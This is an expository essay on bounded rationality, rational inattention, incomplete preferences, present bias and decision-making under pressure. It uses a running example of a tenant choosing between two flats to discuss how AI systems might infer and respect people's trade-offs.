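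The theory also avoids a well-known fault of the logit rule. Suppose a website lists flat B twice, under two photographs. The logit rule treats the listings as separate options and cuts A's share from 73% to 58%. A rationally inattentive tenant who knows that they are the same flat ignores the duplicate, so A keeps its 73%. In the theory, adding an option can also make an existing one *more* popular, because the new option changes what is worth finding out. No model that only adds noise to fixed utilities can produce this effect, and an observer who expected consistent choices would probably call it irrational.

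Some of these predictions depend less on the choice of model than others. According to Maćkowiak and colleagues, any model in which people have noisy information predicts mistakes, and most models of costly information predict that people respond more when the stakes are higher. The exact logit form requires Shannon's measure of information cost. With a different measure, people would still underreact to differences in value, but their choices would follow a different curve.

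The two derivations also have different implications for what would help the tenant. In rational inattention, every mistake comes from something the person hasn't found out. Xing notes that the formula no longer applies when the person already knows that one option is better, since there is nothing left to learn. A tenant who knew for certain that A was worth 50 euros more would always take it. In the model with a fixed default, the tenant can know this and still be drawn to B, as people are by habit. The two tenants' choices could look identical, but information that took no effort to absorb would prevent the first tenant's mistakes and perhaps not the second's.

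### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

How long the person takes to choose is another clue. In the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, the person keeps adding up the difference between the noisy evidence for A and for B, and chooses when the total reaches the threshold for either option (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020, *Resource-rational analysis*).

In a simplified version of the model, the tenant's attention moves between the two flats and each second brings one impression, which favours either A or B. The tenant chooses A as soon as the impressions for A lead by three, and B as soon as those for B lead by three. If 58% of impressions favour A, the tenant chooses A 72% of the time, after 8.4 impressions on average. The drift-diffusion model is the limit of this process as the impressions become very small and very frequent.

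| Impressions favouring A | Lead needed | Tenant chooses A | Average number of impressions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3 | 50% | 9.0 |
| 58% | 3 | 72% | 8.4 |
| 70% | 3 | 93% | 6.4 |
| 58% | 6 | 87% | 28.0 |
| 54% | 6 | 72% | 33.5 |

The log odds of ending up with A equal the required lead multiplied by the log odds that a single impression favours A. If the log odds for a single impression grow in proportion to the difference in utility, we get the logit rule again, with β proportional to the lead. Choice sharpness then depends on how cautious the person is on this occasion and how clearly they see the options, so an AI system can't treat it as a fixed trait to measure once and reuse.

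The table also shows why the model ties choices to response times. A tenant who sees a fairly clear difference and decides quickly will choose A 72% of the time, and so will a tenant who sees about half that difference but waits for twice the lead. An observer can't tell them apart from their choices alone, but the second tenant takes four times as long. For one person with a constant threshold, quick decisions suggest large differences in value, which is why researchers who train AI systems on people's comparisons have become interested in response times. The model can also represent a default tendency by starting the total closer to one threshold, so that choices in line with the default tend to come early.

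A higher threshold makes people more accurate but slower, so the best threshold depends on how much their time is worth. In the example with 58%, raising the lead from three to six makes the better choice 15 percentage points more likely and takes about 20 more impressions. If the flats differ by 50 euros a month and the tenant stays for one month, the higher lead is worthwhile only if the time each impression takes is worth less than about 38 cents to the tenant. For a twelve-month lease, the limit is about 4.56 euros. A system that estimated β from a person's choices of holiday lets would underestimate how carefully they choose a home.

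Lieder and Griffiths report research in which people gathered more evidence before deciding than would have earned them the most reward per second. The tasks were simple perceptual ones, such as judging which way most of the dots on a screen were moving. This finding runs against the common view that people think too little, though judging dots is very different from choosing a flat.

### The best program for a limited machine

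Each of the models above covers one kind of limit. Computer scientists devised a more general definition of good thinking under limits, intended for machines. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian set out this definition, called bounded optimality, in 1995, building on earlier work by Eric Horvitz. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better in the machine's environment. Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison covers only programs the machine can run. Perfect expected-utility maximisation, by contrast, may need more computing than any machine has.

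This definition is based on the program's average performance, so a bounded-optimal program can still make bad decisions. A chess program with one second per move will sometimes miss a win. It is still bounded-optimal unless some other program could find such wins in one second without losing more in other positions.

Lieder and Griffiths apply the idea to people and call this resource-rational analysis. The best heuristic for a person is the one that maximises the expected value of the resulting decision minus the expected value of what the person could otherwise have done with the time and mental resources the heuristic uses. A researcher states the problem that some part of the mind solves, lists the operations the mind could use and the time and mental resources each one takes, and works out the best procedure built from them. The researcher then compares the procedure's predictions with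 people's behaviour and revises the assumptions if the predictions are wrong.

The search costs in Stigler's theory were mostly the costs of collecting facts, such as visiting shops to compare prices. Lieder and Griffiths also count the time and effort of thinking about those facts. Including that effort can favour very simple rules, such as satisficing, which is the best procedure for some problems where information is expensive.

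It can also favour ignoring some considerations, which makes people's trade-offs hard to infer from their choices. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix in which people attend to a consideration according to how much it varies, how much it affects the value of their options, and how much effort attention takes. They assume a standard value for anything they ignore, and move only part of the way from the standard value to the true one for anything they partly attend to. Suppose the tenant takes in only half of the 25-minute difference in commute. At 10 euros a minute, the shorter commute then seems worth 125 euros, less than the 200 euros of extra rent, so the tenant takes B. Across many such choices, a system that assumed full attention would estimate a trade-off rate of 5 euros a minute, half the true rate, because it would mistake the tenant's partial attention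 to the commute for caring less about time.

### A test with late buses

If people allocate their thinking sensibly, they should think more when mistakes matter more and less when time is more valuable. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this on anchoring, a bias that Tversky and Kahneman had made famous. In the original demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop on a number and then estimated how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were biased towards the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial guess, the anchor, and adjust it too little.

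Lieder and colleagues suspected that stopping early might be sensible, because each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less. Their participants predicted when a commuter would catch a bus, given the timetable, when the commuter reached the stop, and ten examples of earlier departures. Showing everyone the examples controlled what they knew, which earlier anchoring experiments had seldom done. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points, worth one cent.

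The researchers recruited 30 people online, and each person made 20 predictions under each of four combinations of penalties for time and error. The time penalty was either zero or 30 points a second. At the higher rate, an answer lost everything in little over three seconds. The error penalty was either zero or 10 points per unit. After excluding six people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers estimated how far the others' predictions moved from the anchor towards the actual departure time.

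| | Errors free | Errors costly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Participants adjusted most when only errors were costly and least when only time was. On average, charging for time cut the adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0%, and charging for errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. When both were costly or neither was, the adjustments were similar and fell in between, as the theory predicts. In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the anchor by first asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a certain time. A late anchor raised the average predicted delay from about 10 minutes to about 12.

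The differences between the cells of the table are better evidence than the absolute values, because the buses' delays were partly random and even an ideal forecaster would have fallen short of 100%. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two levels of each cost, the experiment can't show whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast mode and a slow one. Responding to costs in the right direction is also a weaker achievement than responding by the right amount.

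The mechanism is also somewhat uncertain. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence that people move in a single direction away from an anchor. This may weaken the older account more than the newer one. In the newer account, as *Pause before action* describes it, a person repeatedly considers small changes to the current estimate and is more likely to accept those that make it more probable. Estimates can then move in both directions and still end up too close to the starting point if the person stops early.

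### Deciding how much to think

A person who wants to put the right amount of thought into a choice, such as how much to save for retirement, seems to face a second choice about how much thought that is. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes how this leads to a regress. Because deliberating takes time and effort, a fuller description of the person's problem includes the choice between ways of deliberating. That choice also takes thought, so an even fuller description includes the ways of making it, and so on without end. Each step seems as justified as the one before it. But if the process never stops, it is unclear what problem the person is supposed to solve, or whether it has a solution.

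Some theorists have tried to solve the regress mathematically. Barton Lipman proved in 1991 that the ever-larger problems can converge to a limit that contains every option at every level, and a rational person would take the best option there. Philippe Mongin looked for conditions under which reasoning at every level above a certain point leads to the same action. Thorstad objects that these results have little to do with people of limited capacity. Hardly anyone thinks about how to think about how to think, and the effort needed to solve the problem rises quickly from one level to the next while the benefit soon shrinks.

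Lieder and Griffiths answer that the person doesn't have to solve the problem. Most of the search for good procedures has already happened through evolution, childhood and experience, and the person only has to run one. They accept that choosing the ideal amount of thought every time would be harder than the original decision. Someone with well-adapted habits will therefore sometimes act on impulse and sometimes overthink, so a few such lapses do not refute the theory.

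The assumption that people think for about the right amount of time works well for decisions they make often and get feedback on. It works less well for choosing a flat, because few people rent more than a handful in their lives, and they never find out what the ones they turned down would have been like. Lieder and Griffiths concede that their approach is hard to apply to new environments, and to rare situations in which performance has no critical consequences. An AI system has less reason to make this assumption when the choice was unfamiliar, as are many of the choices people would most like help with.

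A sensible way of thinking can still lead to a choice the person wouldn't want, as when the tenant rejected a better flat because its rent was over the limit. Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, and many later theorists have concluded that a choice reached this way is itself rational. Thorstad prefers to assess the deliberation and the choice separately. His view is more useful for an assistant with time to compare every flat in the city, because the tenant's good reasons for searching with a rent limit are not reasons for the assistant to reject the same flat.

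### Costs that could explain anything

Critics also object that a researcher who can choose the costs freely can make any behaviour look optimal, a complaint that applies to search costs too. Given any choice probabilities in which every option has some chance, we can assign the options any utilities, and the formula for p will reproduce those probabilities if we set the default q(a) in proportion to p(a)exp(−βU(a)). The tenant who takes flat A 40% of the time may prefer A by 50 euros and have a default that gives A a 20% chance, or may prefer B by 50 euros and have a default that gives A a 65% chance.

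*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for a single set of prior beliefs, a rationally inattentive person can show the same choice probabilities as any model that adds random noise to utilities, if the cost of information is chosen to suit. Choices in one setting therefore can't establish that someone is allocating attention rationally, because random noise would explain them equally well.

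Lieder and Griffiths warn that, at worst, their approach could become a template for "as-if" explanations that are only slightly less unrealistic than the old ones. They ask researchers to measure limits such as processing speed and memory separately from the behaviour they want to explain. Where that is impossible, a model should have to predict something it wasn't built to fit. They admit that these limits remain difficult to measure, and that researchers may publish only the analyses in which people look sensible.

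The bus experiment partly meets this standard, because the researchers set the costs and stated in advance which way behaviour should change. The finding that people judge moving dots too slowly also helps, because it shows that the approach can lead to the conclusion that people are not making the best use of their time.

An AI system can use the experimenters' method on a small scale by changing something that should affect the default but not what the person wants. Suppose the default is 20% only because the website lists B first, and would be 80% if it listed A first. The tenant would then choose A 40% of the time when B is listed first and 92% of the time when A is. The log odds are −0.39 and 2.39, and their average is 1, which is the value of βd without any default. The system would learn that the tenant prefers A, but would still need to vary the rents to find out by how much.

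## Values that cannot be put on one scale

Varying the rents will reveal a tenant's trade-off rate only if the tenant has one, and Simon doubted that people generally do. Classical theory gives every outcome a single pay-off, so it "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples", as Simon wrote in 1955. He suggested giving each outcome a list of pay-offs (a vector) instead, with one for each thing that matters.

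### A pay-off for each good

A person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and these have no common unit. Simon pointed out that a group has the same difficulty, because there is a pay-off for each member, and so does a person facing an uncertain option, because there is a pay-off for each possible outcome. Economists usually combine the separate values into a single number. For the jobs, they draw indifference curves, which join combinations the person likes equally, and for the uncertain option, they weight the pay-offs by probability. Simon thought nobody had found a satisfactory method for the group.

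Simon's own rule works for all of these. It requires every pay-off on the list to reach its own aspiration level. The tenant followed it by limiting both rent and commute. If a job seeker wants at least 40,000 euros a year and at least 5 out of 10 for both climate and prestige, a job that pays 45,000 euros and scores 6 for climate and 5 for prestige passes. Two flatmates can also use the rule. If one can't pay more than 600 euros and the other won't travel for more than 40 minutes, any flat within both limits is acceptable, and nobody has to say how much of one flatmate's money the other's time is worth.

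The rule doesn't rank two jobs that both pass, and it rejects a job that pays 90,000 but scores 4 for climate. Simon accepted this because he thought people lacked the weights that a full ranking would need. That could mean the weights exist but people can't find them, or that the weights don't exist. Later theorists worked out the second possibility in detail.

### When neither flat is better

A person has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, they neither prefer one to the other nor consider them equally good. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory for people with such preferences. He doubted both that people's preferences are complete and that rationality requires them to be.

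Suppose the tenant would accept any trade-off rate from 6 to 12 euros a month for each minute of commuting, and regards none of them as the right one. The tenant prefers one flat to another if it is better at every rate in the range. At 6 euros, flat A's shorter commute is worth 150 euros, which is less than the 200 euros of extra rent, so B is better by 50. At 12 euros it is worth 300, so A is better by 100. Neither flat is better at every rate, so the tenant does not rank them.

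If the landlord takes 10 euros off the rent of flat A, B is still better by 40 euros at the tenant's lowest rate and A is better by 110 euros at the highest, so the flats remain unranked. A tenant with a single rate of 8 euros, who had found the flats equally good, would now choose A. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. For the tenant with a range of rates to prefer A, the landlord would have to cut its rent by more than 50 euros in total.

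Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a general version of this in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. They dropped completeness, kept independence and slightly strengthened continuity. Any preferences that meet these conditions can be described by a set of utility functions, where one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. More than one set can describe the same preferences. For the flats, the rates 6 and 12 give the same ranking as the whole range because A's lead over B changes steadily between them, so a system would need to find only those two rates.

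Aumann had looked for a single utility function that agrees with every preference the person has. A rate of 9 euros would do this for the tenant, since a flat that wins at every rate from 6 to 12 also wins at 9. But as Dubra and colleagues point out, nobody can recover the original preferences from such a function. An AI system that has stored only the 9 will rank A ahead by 25 euros, without showing that the tenant has no preference between the flats.

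A gap in someone's preferences can also come from their beliefs. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) separates indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. A tenant who can't say how likely the new rail line is might learn that from the city's building plans, but can't learn from them what a minute is worth. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. The student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, and still find neither option better. A minority of philosophers hold instead that one option is better or the two are equal, but we can't tell which of these is true.

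An AI system may also assign the tenant a range of 6 to 12 only because it has seen few choices, even though the tenant has a firm rate of 10. Observing more choices would narrow that range, but would not narrow a range that exists because the tenant's preferences are incomplete.

### Could the flats be on a par?

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks many such pairs are comparable after all. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to be the greater creative genius, but they aren't equal, because a slightly more brilliant Mozart still wouldn't be greater than Michelangelo. A dreadful sculptor is clearly worse than Mozart, and we can imagine him improving in small steps until he matches Michelangelo. No small step seems big enough to turn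 a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument from small steps relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Similarly, taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet eventually no heap is left. The objection seems strong to me against that argument, but it does not affect the small-improvement test.

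Whether the flats are on a par or incomparable affects what counts as a good reason for choosing. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, finds it plausible that nobody can justify a choice between incomparable options. If the flats are on a par, a person can rationally choose either.

Chang also warns against comparing options by giving each one a range of values. Joshua Gert had proposed that one item is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. At 6 to 12 euros a minute, flat A scores between minus 1,440 and minus 1,320, and with 10 euros off the rent it scores between minus 1,430 and minus 1,310. The ranges overlap, so Gert's rule wouldn't rank the cheaper flat above the same flat at the higher rent. Comparing the two at one rate at a time avoids this mistake, because the cheaper one scores 10 euros higher at every rate.

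### Paying to end up where you started

The standard argument that rational preferences must be complete is a money pump, like the one against circular preferences. Suppose the tenant is offered flat A at 1,200 euros a month. An agent proposes swapping it for B, and since the tenant ranks neither flat above the other nor considers them equal, the tenant may agree. The agent then offers A again at 1,220 euros. The tenant still can't rank it against B, so may agree again, and ends up with the same flat for 20 euros more a month.

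*There are no coherence theorems*, an online essay, replies that nothing forces the tenant to make the second swap. The tenant can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They gave up A at 1,200, so they refuse it at 1,220 and keep B, which they like no less. The essay shows that people can always follow this policy without acting against a preference, as long as their preferences aren't circular, they know what offers are coming and they plan ahead.

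Defenders of completeness object that the cheaper offer is no longer available at the second swap, so it shouldn't affect a choice between the remaining flats. This is a fair challenge to a theory of what is rational at each moment, but it matters less for an AI agent, which can keep a list of refused offers and whose principal is affected by the result of the whole sequence.

### Putting off the decision

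The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir proposed in *Choice under Conflict* that people tend to postpone a decision when the trade-off is difficult. In one of their scenarios, students imagined a one-day sale. 34% said they would wait when the shop offered only a popular Sony CD player for 99 dollars, and 46% when it also offered a top-of-the-range Aiwa for 169 dollars. Someone who gives each option a fixed value and takes the highest should not become less willing to buy because the shop has added a second player.

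Later research has cast doubt on the link between conflict and delay. Researchers re-examined the published data and ran 40 large replications, some close to the original designs and some looser, with 26,703 participants in total. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* describes seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, except when one option was clearly best. This happened whether or not the options conflicted, and even when waiting cost people money. An AI system therefore shouldn't take a tenant's hesitation as evidence that two flats are unranked, since the tenant may hesitate because choosing a home is important.

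### Preferences made on the spot

Much better evidence that people lack fixed trade-off rates comes from preference reversals, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in the early 1970s. They ran one of their experiments in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played for real money. One bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average.

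When asked to choose between the two bets, the gamblers took each about equally often. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put a higher price on the one with the large prize about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% set a higher price on the bet with the large prize. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the result with their own incentives and controls, but found the reversals again.

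A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the amounts of money when they name a price, and more to the chance of winning when they choose. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the form of the question affects which preference they construct. If this applies to flats, a system that asks the tenant to price a minute of commuting may get a different rate from one that asks the tenant to choose between pairs of flats, and neither rate is necessarily the tenant's "real" one.

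Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, suggest that people resolve conflict by looking for reasons that would justify a decision. Shafir tested a consequence of this with a custody case. One parent was average in every respect, and the other had a close bond with the child and a high income but travelled a lot and had health problems. In one group, 64% chose to award custody to the second parent, and in another group, 55% chose to deny custody to that same parent. Shafir attributed this to people looking for good features when choosing and bad ones when rejecting. *Accentuation and compatibility* reports a large replication of all eight of his scenarios, which found no consistent effect.

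*Opportunity Cost Neglect* illustrates the same process with a customer who couldn't decide between a Pioneer stereo for 1,000 dollars and a Sony for 700. The salesman asked whether he would rather have the Pioneer, or the Sony and 300 dollars' worth of CDs, and he bought the Sony at once. The salesman had told him nothing new, since he could already work out the difference in price. An AI assistant that describes flat B as "flat B and a weekend away every month" could settle the tenant's choice just as quickly, but it would do much to create the preference it then satisfied.

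Sometimes people can learn how much they value something only by experiencing it. Simon remarked that a creature doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. Trying the longer commute for a month might give the tenant a rate that is better founded than one based on any description.

### Trade-offs people refuse to make

People also reject some trade-offs as improper. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked participants in 2000 to judge a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to save a five-year-old boy with a liver transplant. In one version, the operation would cost a million dollars that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and doctors' salaries. Tetlock called this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against money. In the other version, which Tetlock called a tragic trade-off, the administrator could save only one of two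 boys.

Participants thought better of an administrator who deliberated for a long time over the two boys, but worse of one who did so over the million dollars, even if he then saved the child. These judgements suggest that an assistant can offend its principal merely by asking for a price, though they were about imaginary officials and don't show how people behave when they have to set a hospital's budget.

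Someone can refuse a trade-off and still have complete preferences. A person who would give up any amount of another good to save a boy's life has a definite ranking, in which the boy's life comes first and the other good only breaks ties. Such a ranking violates continuity, and no finite trade-off rate can describe it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes building one into AI systems, so that an instruction to shut down outranks any amount of success at a task. A system should be slower to assume that a person's everyday values are ranked this way, because people who say no money could justify risking their lives often take small risks for money, such as crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

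### Today against next month

The person who counted everything after today at half its value, and so put off a task, had what economists call present bias. In the usual formula, 1 euro today counts as 1, and 1 euro in t months counts as bδ^t. The δ is an ordinary monthly discount, and b is the extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. For the person with the task, b was 0.5 and δ was 1. (Economists usually write β for b, but here β is choice sharpness.)

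Suppose b is 0.8 and δ is 0.99, and a landlord offers a tenant a refund of 100 euros in December or 115 euros the following January. A year before the December payment, the tenant values the December refund at 100 × 0.8 × 0.99^12, or 70.9 euros, and the January refund at 115 × 0.8 × 0.99^13, or 80.7 euros, so the tenant plans to wait. When December comes, the tenant values the December refund at the full 100 euros and the January refund at 115 × 0.8 × 0.99, or 91.1 euros, and takes the 100 euros. Without the extra discount, the January refund would be worth about 14% more than the December one whenever the tenant compared them, so the tenant would still wait.

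The tenant's trade-off rate depends on when they choose. A year ahead, they would give up 1 euro in December for 1.01 euros in January, but when December comes, they want 1.26 euros in January instead. The tenant may sincerely tell an AI agent handling the refund to wait and, a year later, just as sincerely tell it not to.

People who foresee the change may try to limit their own later choices. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported in 2002 that people set themselves deadlines and did better work as a result, but that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else improved work more. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) repeated one of their studies with adult participants and did not get the same results. This weakens the case for an assistant that helps its principal by imposing deadlines, though it doesn't test the discounting formula.

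### What an AI system can do with an unranked pair

A system must detect that a person hasn't ranked two options before it can respond to that. Developers who train language models on comparisons usually make people pick one of two answers, with no way to say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the system, because they may choose differently each time.

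Suppose the tenant tosses a coin to choose between the two flats. A system that uses the Boltzmann rule, with no default tendency, will take the even split to mean that the flats are equally good and infer a rate of 8 euros. If the landlord then takes 40 euros off flat A, the tenant still doesn't rank the flats and still tosses a coin, but the system now infers 6.40 euros. To fit both results, it will lower its estimate of β and treat the tenant as careless.

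Wang argues that the usual methods for handling several objectives can't detect the gap either. A weighted sum always produces a winner or a tie. The main alternative keeps the Pareto front, which is the set of options that no other option beats on all objectives. Flats A and B are on it, but so is a flat for 3,000 euros with a 19-minute commute, which this tenant would reject at every rate from 6 to 12.

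As a remedy, Wang proposes a set of reward functions with slightly different weights, each representing a trade-off the person could accept. The system acts only when all of them give the same ranking. With one function at 6 euros and another at 12, it would reject the 3,000-euro flat and find that it can't rank A and B. Wang hasn't tested the idea. Finding the right range is difficult because few people can reliably tell "I can't compare these" from "I don't know" or "I don't mind". An assistant could ask in plain terms whether 10 euros off either rent would settle the choice.

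Once it has found an unranked pair, the system still has to do something.

| Response | Result for the flats | Possible cost to the tenant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the rates | Flat A, by 25 euros at a rate of 9 | Up to 50 euros a month, if the tenant would have settled on 6 |
| Ask for a single rate | Depends on the answer | Time, and a rate shaped by the question |
| Offer both flats | The tenant picks one or waits | Time, and perhaps losing both flats |
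| Keep the current home | No move | Missing a better home |

Averaging is quick and does little harm in small choices. Wang thinks it would be entirely appropriate to toss a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but not for Sartre's student to settle his choice that way. Averaging is more worrying when an agent makes hundreds of choices at 9 euros a minute and gradually arranges the tenant's life around a rate the tenant never adopted. It may still be unavoidable when there is no time to ask. A self-driving car has to constantly weigh safety against comfort and progress, using weights that engineers have tuned in test scenarios, and it can't ask the passenger about each hard choice.

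Asking the tenant respects their authority over the decision, but the casino experiment shows that the answer can depend heavily on how the question is asked. It helps to ask for reasons as well. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, note that a preference ordering looks the same whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. A tenant who explains that they want to be home before their daughter's bedtime tells the assistant more than a number would, including that a minute may be worth much more before eight in the evening than after.

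If the assistant offers both flats, it doesn't have to invent a rate. Wang describes researchers who did this on a large scale for liver transplants in the United States. They simulated hundreds of rules for sharing organs between regions, identified the rules that were beaten on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. For the tenant, the assistant could discard the flats that lose at every rate from 6 to 12 and show the few that remain. Comparing them takes the tenant some time, which is easier to justify for a year's lease than for a train ticket.

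Keeping the current home protects the tenant from the money pump, but it can also leave them paying more rent. Suppose the tenant lives in flat A at 1,200 euros, and moving to B would later let them move to a flat identical to A at 1,180. An agent that moves only for a definite improvement will refuse B and never reach the cheaper flat. The tenant may not notice the loss, because people tend to favour what they already have. A replication of the original experiments on this tendency found strong support for it in three of four scenarios, including choices between jobs and between investments.

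## Deadlines, scarcity, other people and persuasion

So far the tenant has mostly chosen alone and without time pressure. In practice, a letting agent sets a deadline, an employer has views on where staff should live, the tenant can't afford some flats, and an AI assistant recommends one of the rest. Each of these can change which flat the tenant chooses, even if the tenant's trade-off rate stays at 10 euros a minute.

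### Four routes into a choice

Outside pressure can remove options, add a penalty or reward, reduce how much a person thinks, or change what they are willing to say. In the formula for a person with limited capacity, p(a) ∝ q(a)exp(βU(a)), removing an option sets its default probability q(a) to zero, so the person never chooses it, however high its utility. A penalty or reward adds a term s(a) to the utility, which gives exp(β[U(a) + s(a)]). Hurry and distraction lower β, which gives the default probabilities more influence. Pressure on what people say affects a separate choice between possible answers, in which the person weighs the truth against how the listener will react, and leaves the choice between flats unchanged.

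Suppose the employer expects staff to live near the office, and meeting that expectation is worth 100 euros a month to the tenant. Flat A, the nearer one, was already better by 50 euros, so it is now better by 150. With a β of 0.02, the chance that the tenant takes A rises from 73% to 95%. An observer who knows β but doesn't know about the employer's expectation will correctly infer that A is better by 150 euros, but will attribute all of it to the commute. Flat A costs 200 euros more and saves 25 minutes, so the observer infers a rate of (200 + 150)/25, or 14 euros a minute instead of 10.

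The table compares this case with an example of each other route.

| Pressure on the tenant | Change in the formula | Chance of taking A | Rate an observer infers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 73% | 10 euros |
| A's landlord wants a deposit the tenant can't raise | A's default probability becomes 0 | 0% | Below 8 euros |
| The employer expects staff to live nearby | A's utility rises by 100 | 95% | 14 euros |
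| A deadline halves the thinking applied | β falls from 0.02 to 0.01 | 62% | 9 euros |
| The tenant exaggerates to please the employer | None | 73% | 15 euros if the tenant says 15, 10 from choices |

An observer could separate the employer's 100 euros from the tenant's own rate by varying the commute. If the employer expects the tenant to choose the nearer flat, however small the difference, the tenant will pay up to 350 euros extra to save 25 minutes and up to 600 to save 50. The second 25 minutes add 250 euros, so the tenant's own rate is 10 euros a minute, and the remaining 100 euros comes from the employer's expectation. This method fails if the employer's approval grows with every minute saved, because the observer then can't tell from choices between flats how much of the rate is the tenant's own.

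### Deciding by noon

Lowering β models hurry only as a loss of accuracy. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, found signs that hurry can also change how people choose. They first simulated ten ways of choosing on a computer. The most thorough one weights every feature of every option and adds up the results. Another, called elimination by aspects, starts with the most important feature, drops every option that falls below a cut-off on it, and moves on to the next feature.

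The researchers measured effort by counting small mental steps, such as reading a number or comparing two. They scored each method on a scale where choosing at random is 0 and the thorough method with unlimited time is 1. Elimination by aspects averaged 0.69 without a limit and 0.56 with a limit of 50 steps. Under that limit, the thorough method fell to about 0.2 in one type of problem, and elimination was the most accurate method in three of the four types. A rushed person does better to look roughly at every option than carefully at only some.

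To see whether people adapt in this way, the researchers had 16 students choose between gambles with prizes of up to $9.99. The students moved a mouse over boxes on a screen to reveal the payoffs and probabilities. With a limit of 15 seconds, they opened about 17 boxes per choice instead of 35, and looked at each for 0.49 seconds instead of 0.67. The share of time they spent on the most likely outcome rose from 37% to 40%. The students also compared the gambles more often on one outcome at a time, as elimination requires, but this shift was slight and narrowly missed statistical significance. Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, sped up without changing their method.

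Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first work faster, then look at less information, and change their method only when that isn't enough. The evidence comes from 26 students in two separate experiments, so this sequence remains a plausible hypothesis. The general direction is better supported. Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1999 that people judging facts under time pressure also look up less information and compare feature by feature more often.

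People with only 15 seconds to choose may use a simple method because they have no time for anything else, so their choice of method is little evidence of how well they adapt. The experiments in *When time is money* made delay costly instead. People generally adapted to this too, but they earned less when told to aim for accuracy than when told to save effort, so trying to be careful can make a hurried choice worse.

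If the tenant compares only the rents before the agent's noon deadline, they will take B. A system can wrongly infer from this that the tenant cares little about the commute, unless it has a record of how long they had and which details they opened.

### Short of money

Worry could reduce thinking even when people have plenty of time. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) argue that money problems take up attention that poor people need for other decisions. They asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall how they would handle expenses such as a car repair, and gave them reasoning puzzles and a test of impulse control. Poorer and richer shoppers did about equally well when the repair cost $150, but when it cost $1,500 the poorer half did clearly worse, while the richer half did as well as at $150. The pattern appeared in three experiments of about 100 people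 each, including one that paid for correct answers.

The team also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in southern India, who get most of their income once a year. Before the harvest, 78% had recently pawned belongings, compared with 4% afterwards. The same farmers solved an average of 4.35 out of 10 puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 after. Harvest dates differed between farms, so the researchers could control for the season. Results were similar for 316 farmers who had finished harvesting but had not yet been paid, so tiredness from the harvest is an unlikely explanation. Mani and colleagues put the effects at about 13 IQ points.

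Attempts to repeat this kind of result have mostly been disappointing. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, re-ran 20 scarcity studies online, with samples two and a half times the original size. Only four gave significant results, and three of those involved financial or consumer decisions by people who had just been given a financial constraint to think about. Reminders of scarcity had little effect on cognitive ability. The audit covered only studies that could run online, so it didn't test the farmers' result.

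Szecsi, Bognar and Szaszi (2025), in *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor*, used a much larger sample of 4,280 people in Hungary. Before a test of attention, some people saw phrases such as "unpaid bills" or "original Rolex", and others saw neutral phrases. The scarcity phrases did not affect poorer and richer people differently. But they brought scarcity to mind without making people worry about money, so they were a weaker trigger than a large repair bill. The paper cites a review of 13 earlier studies that found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations, with widely varying results.

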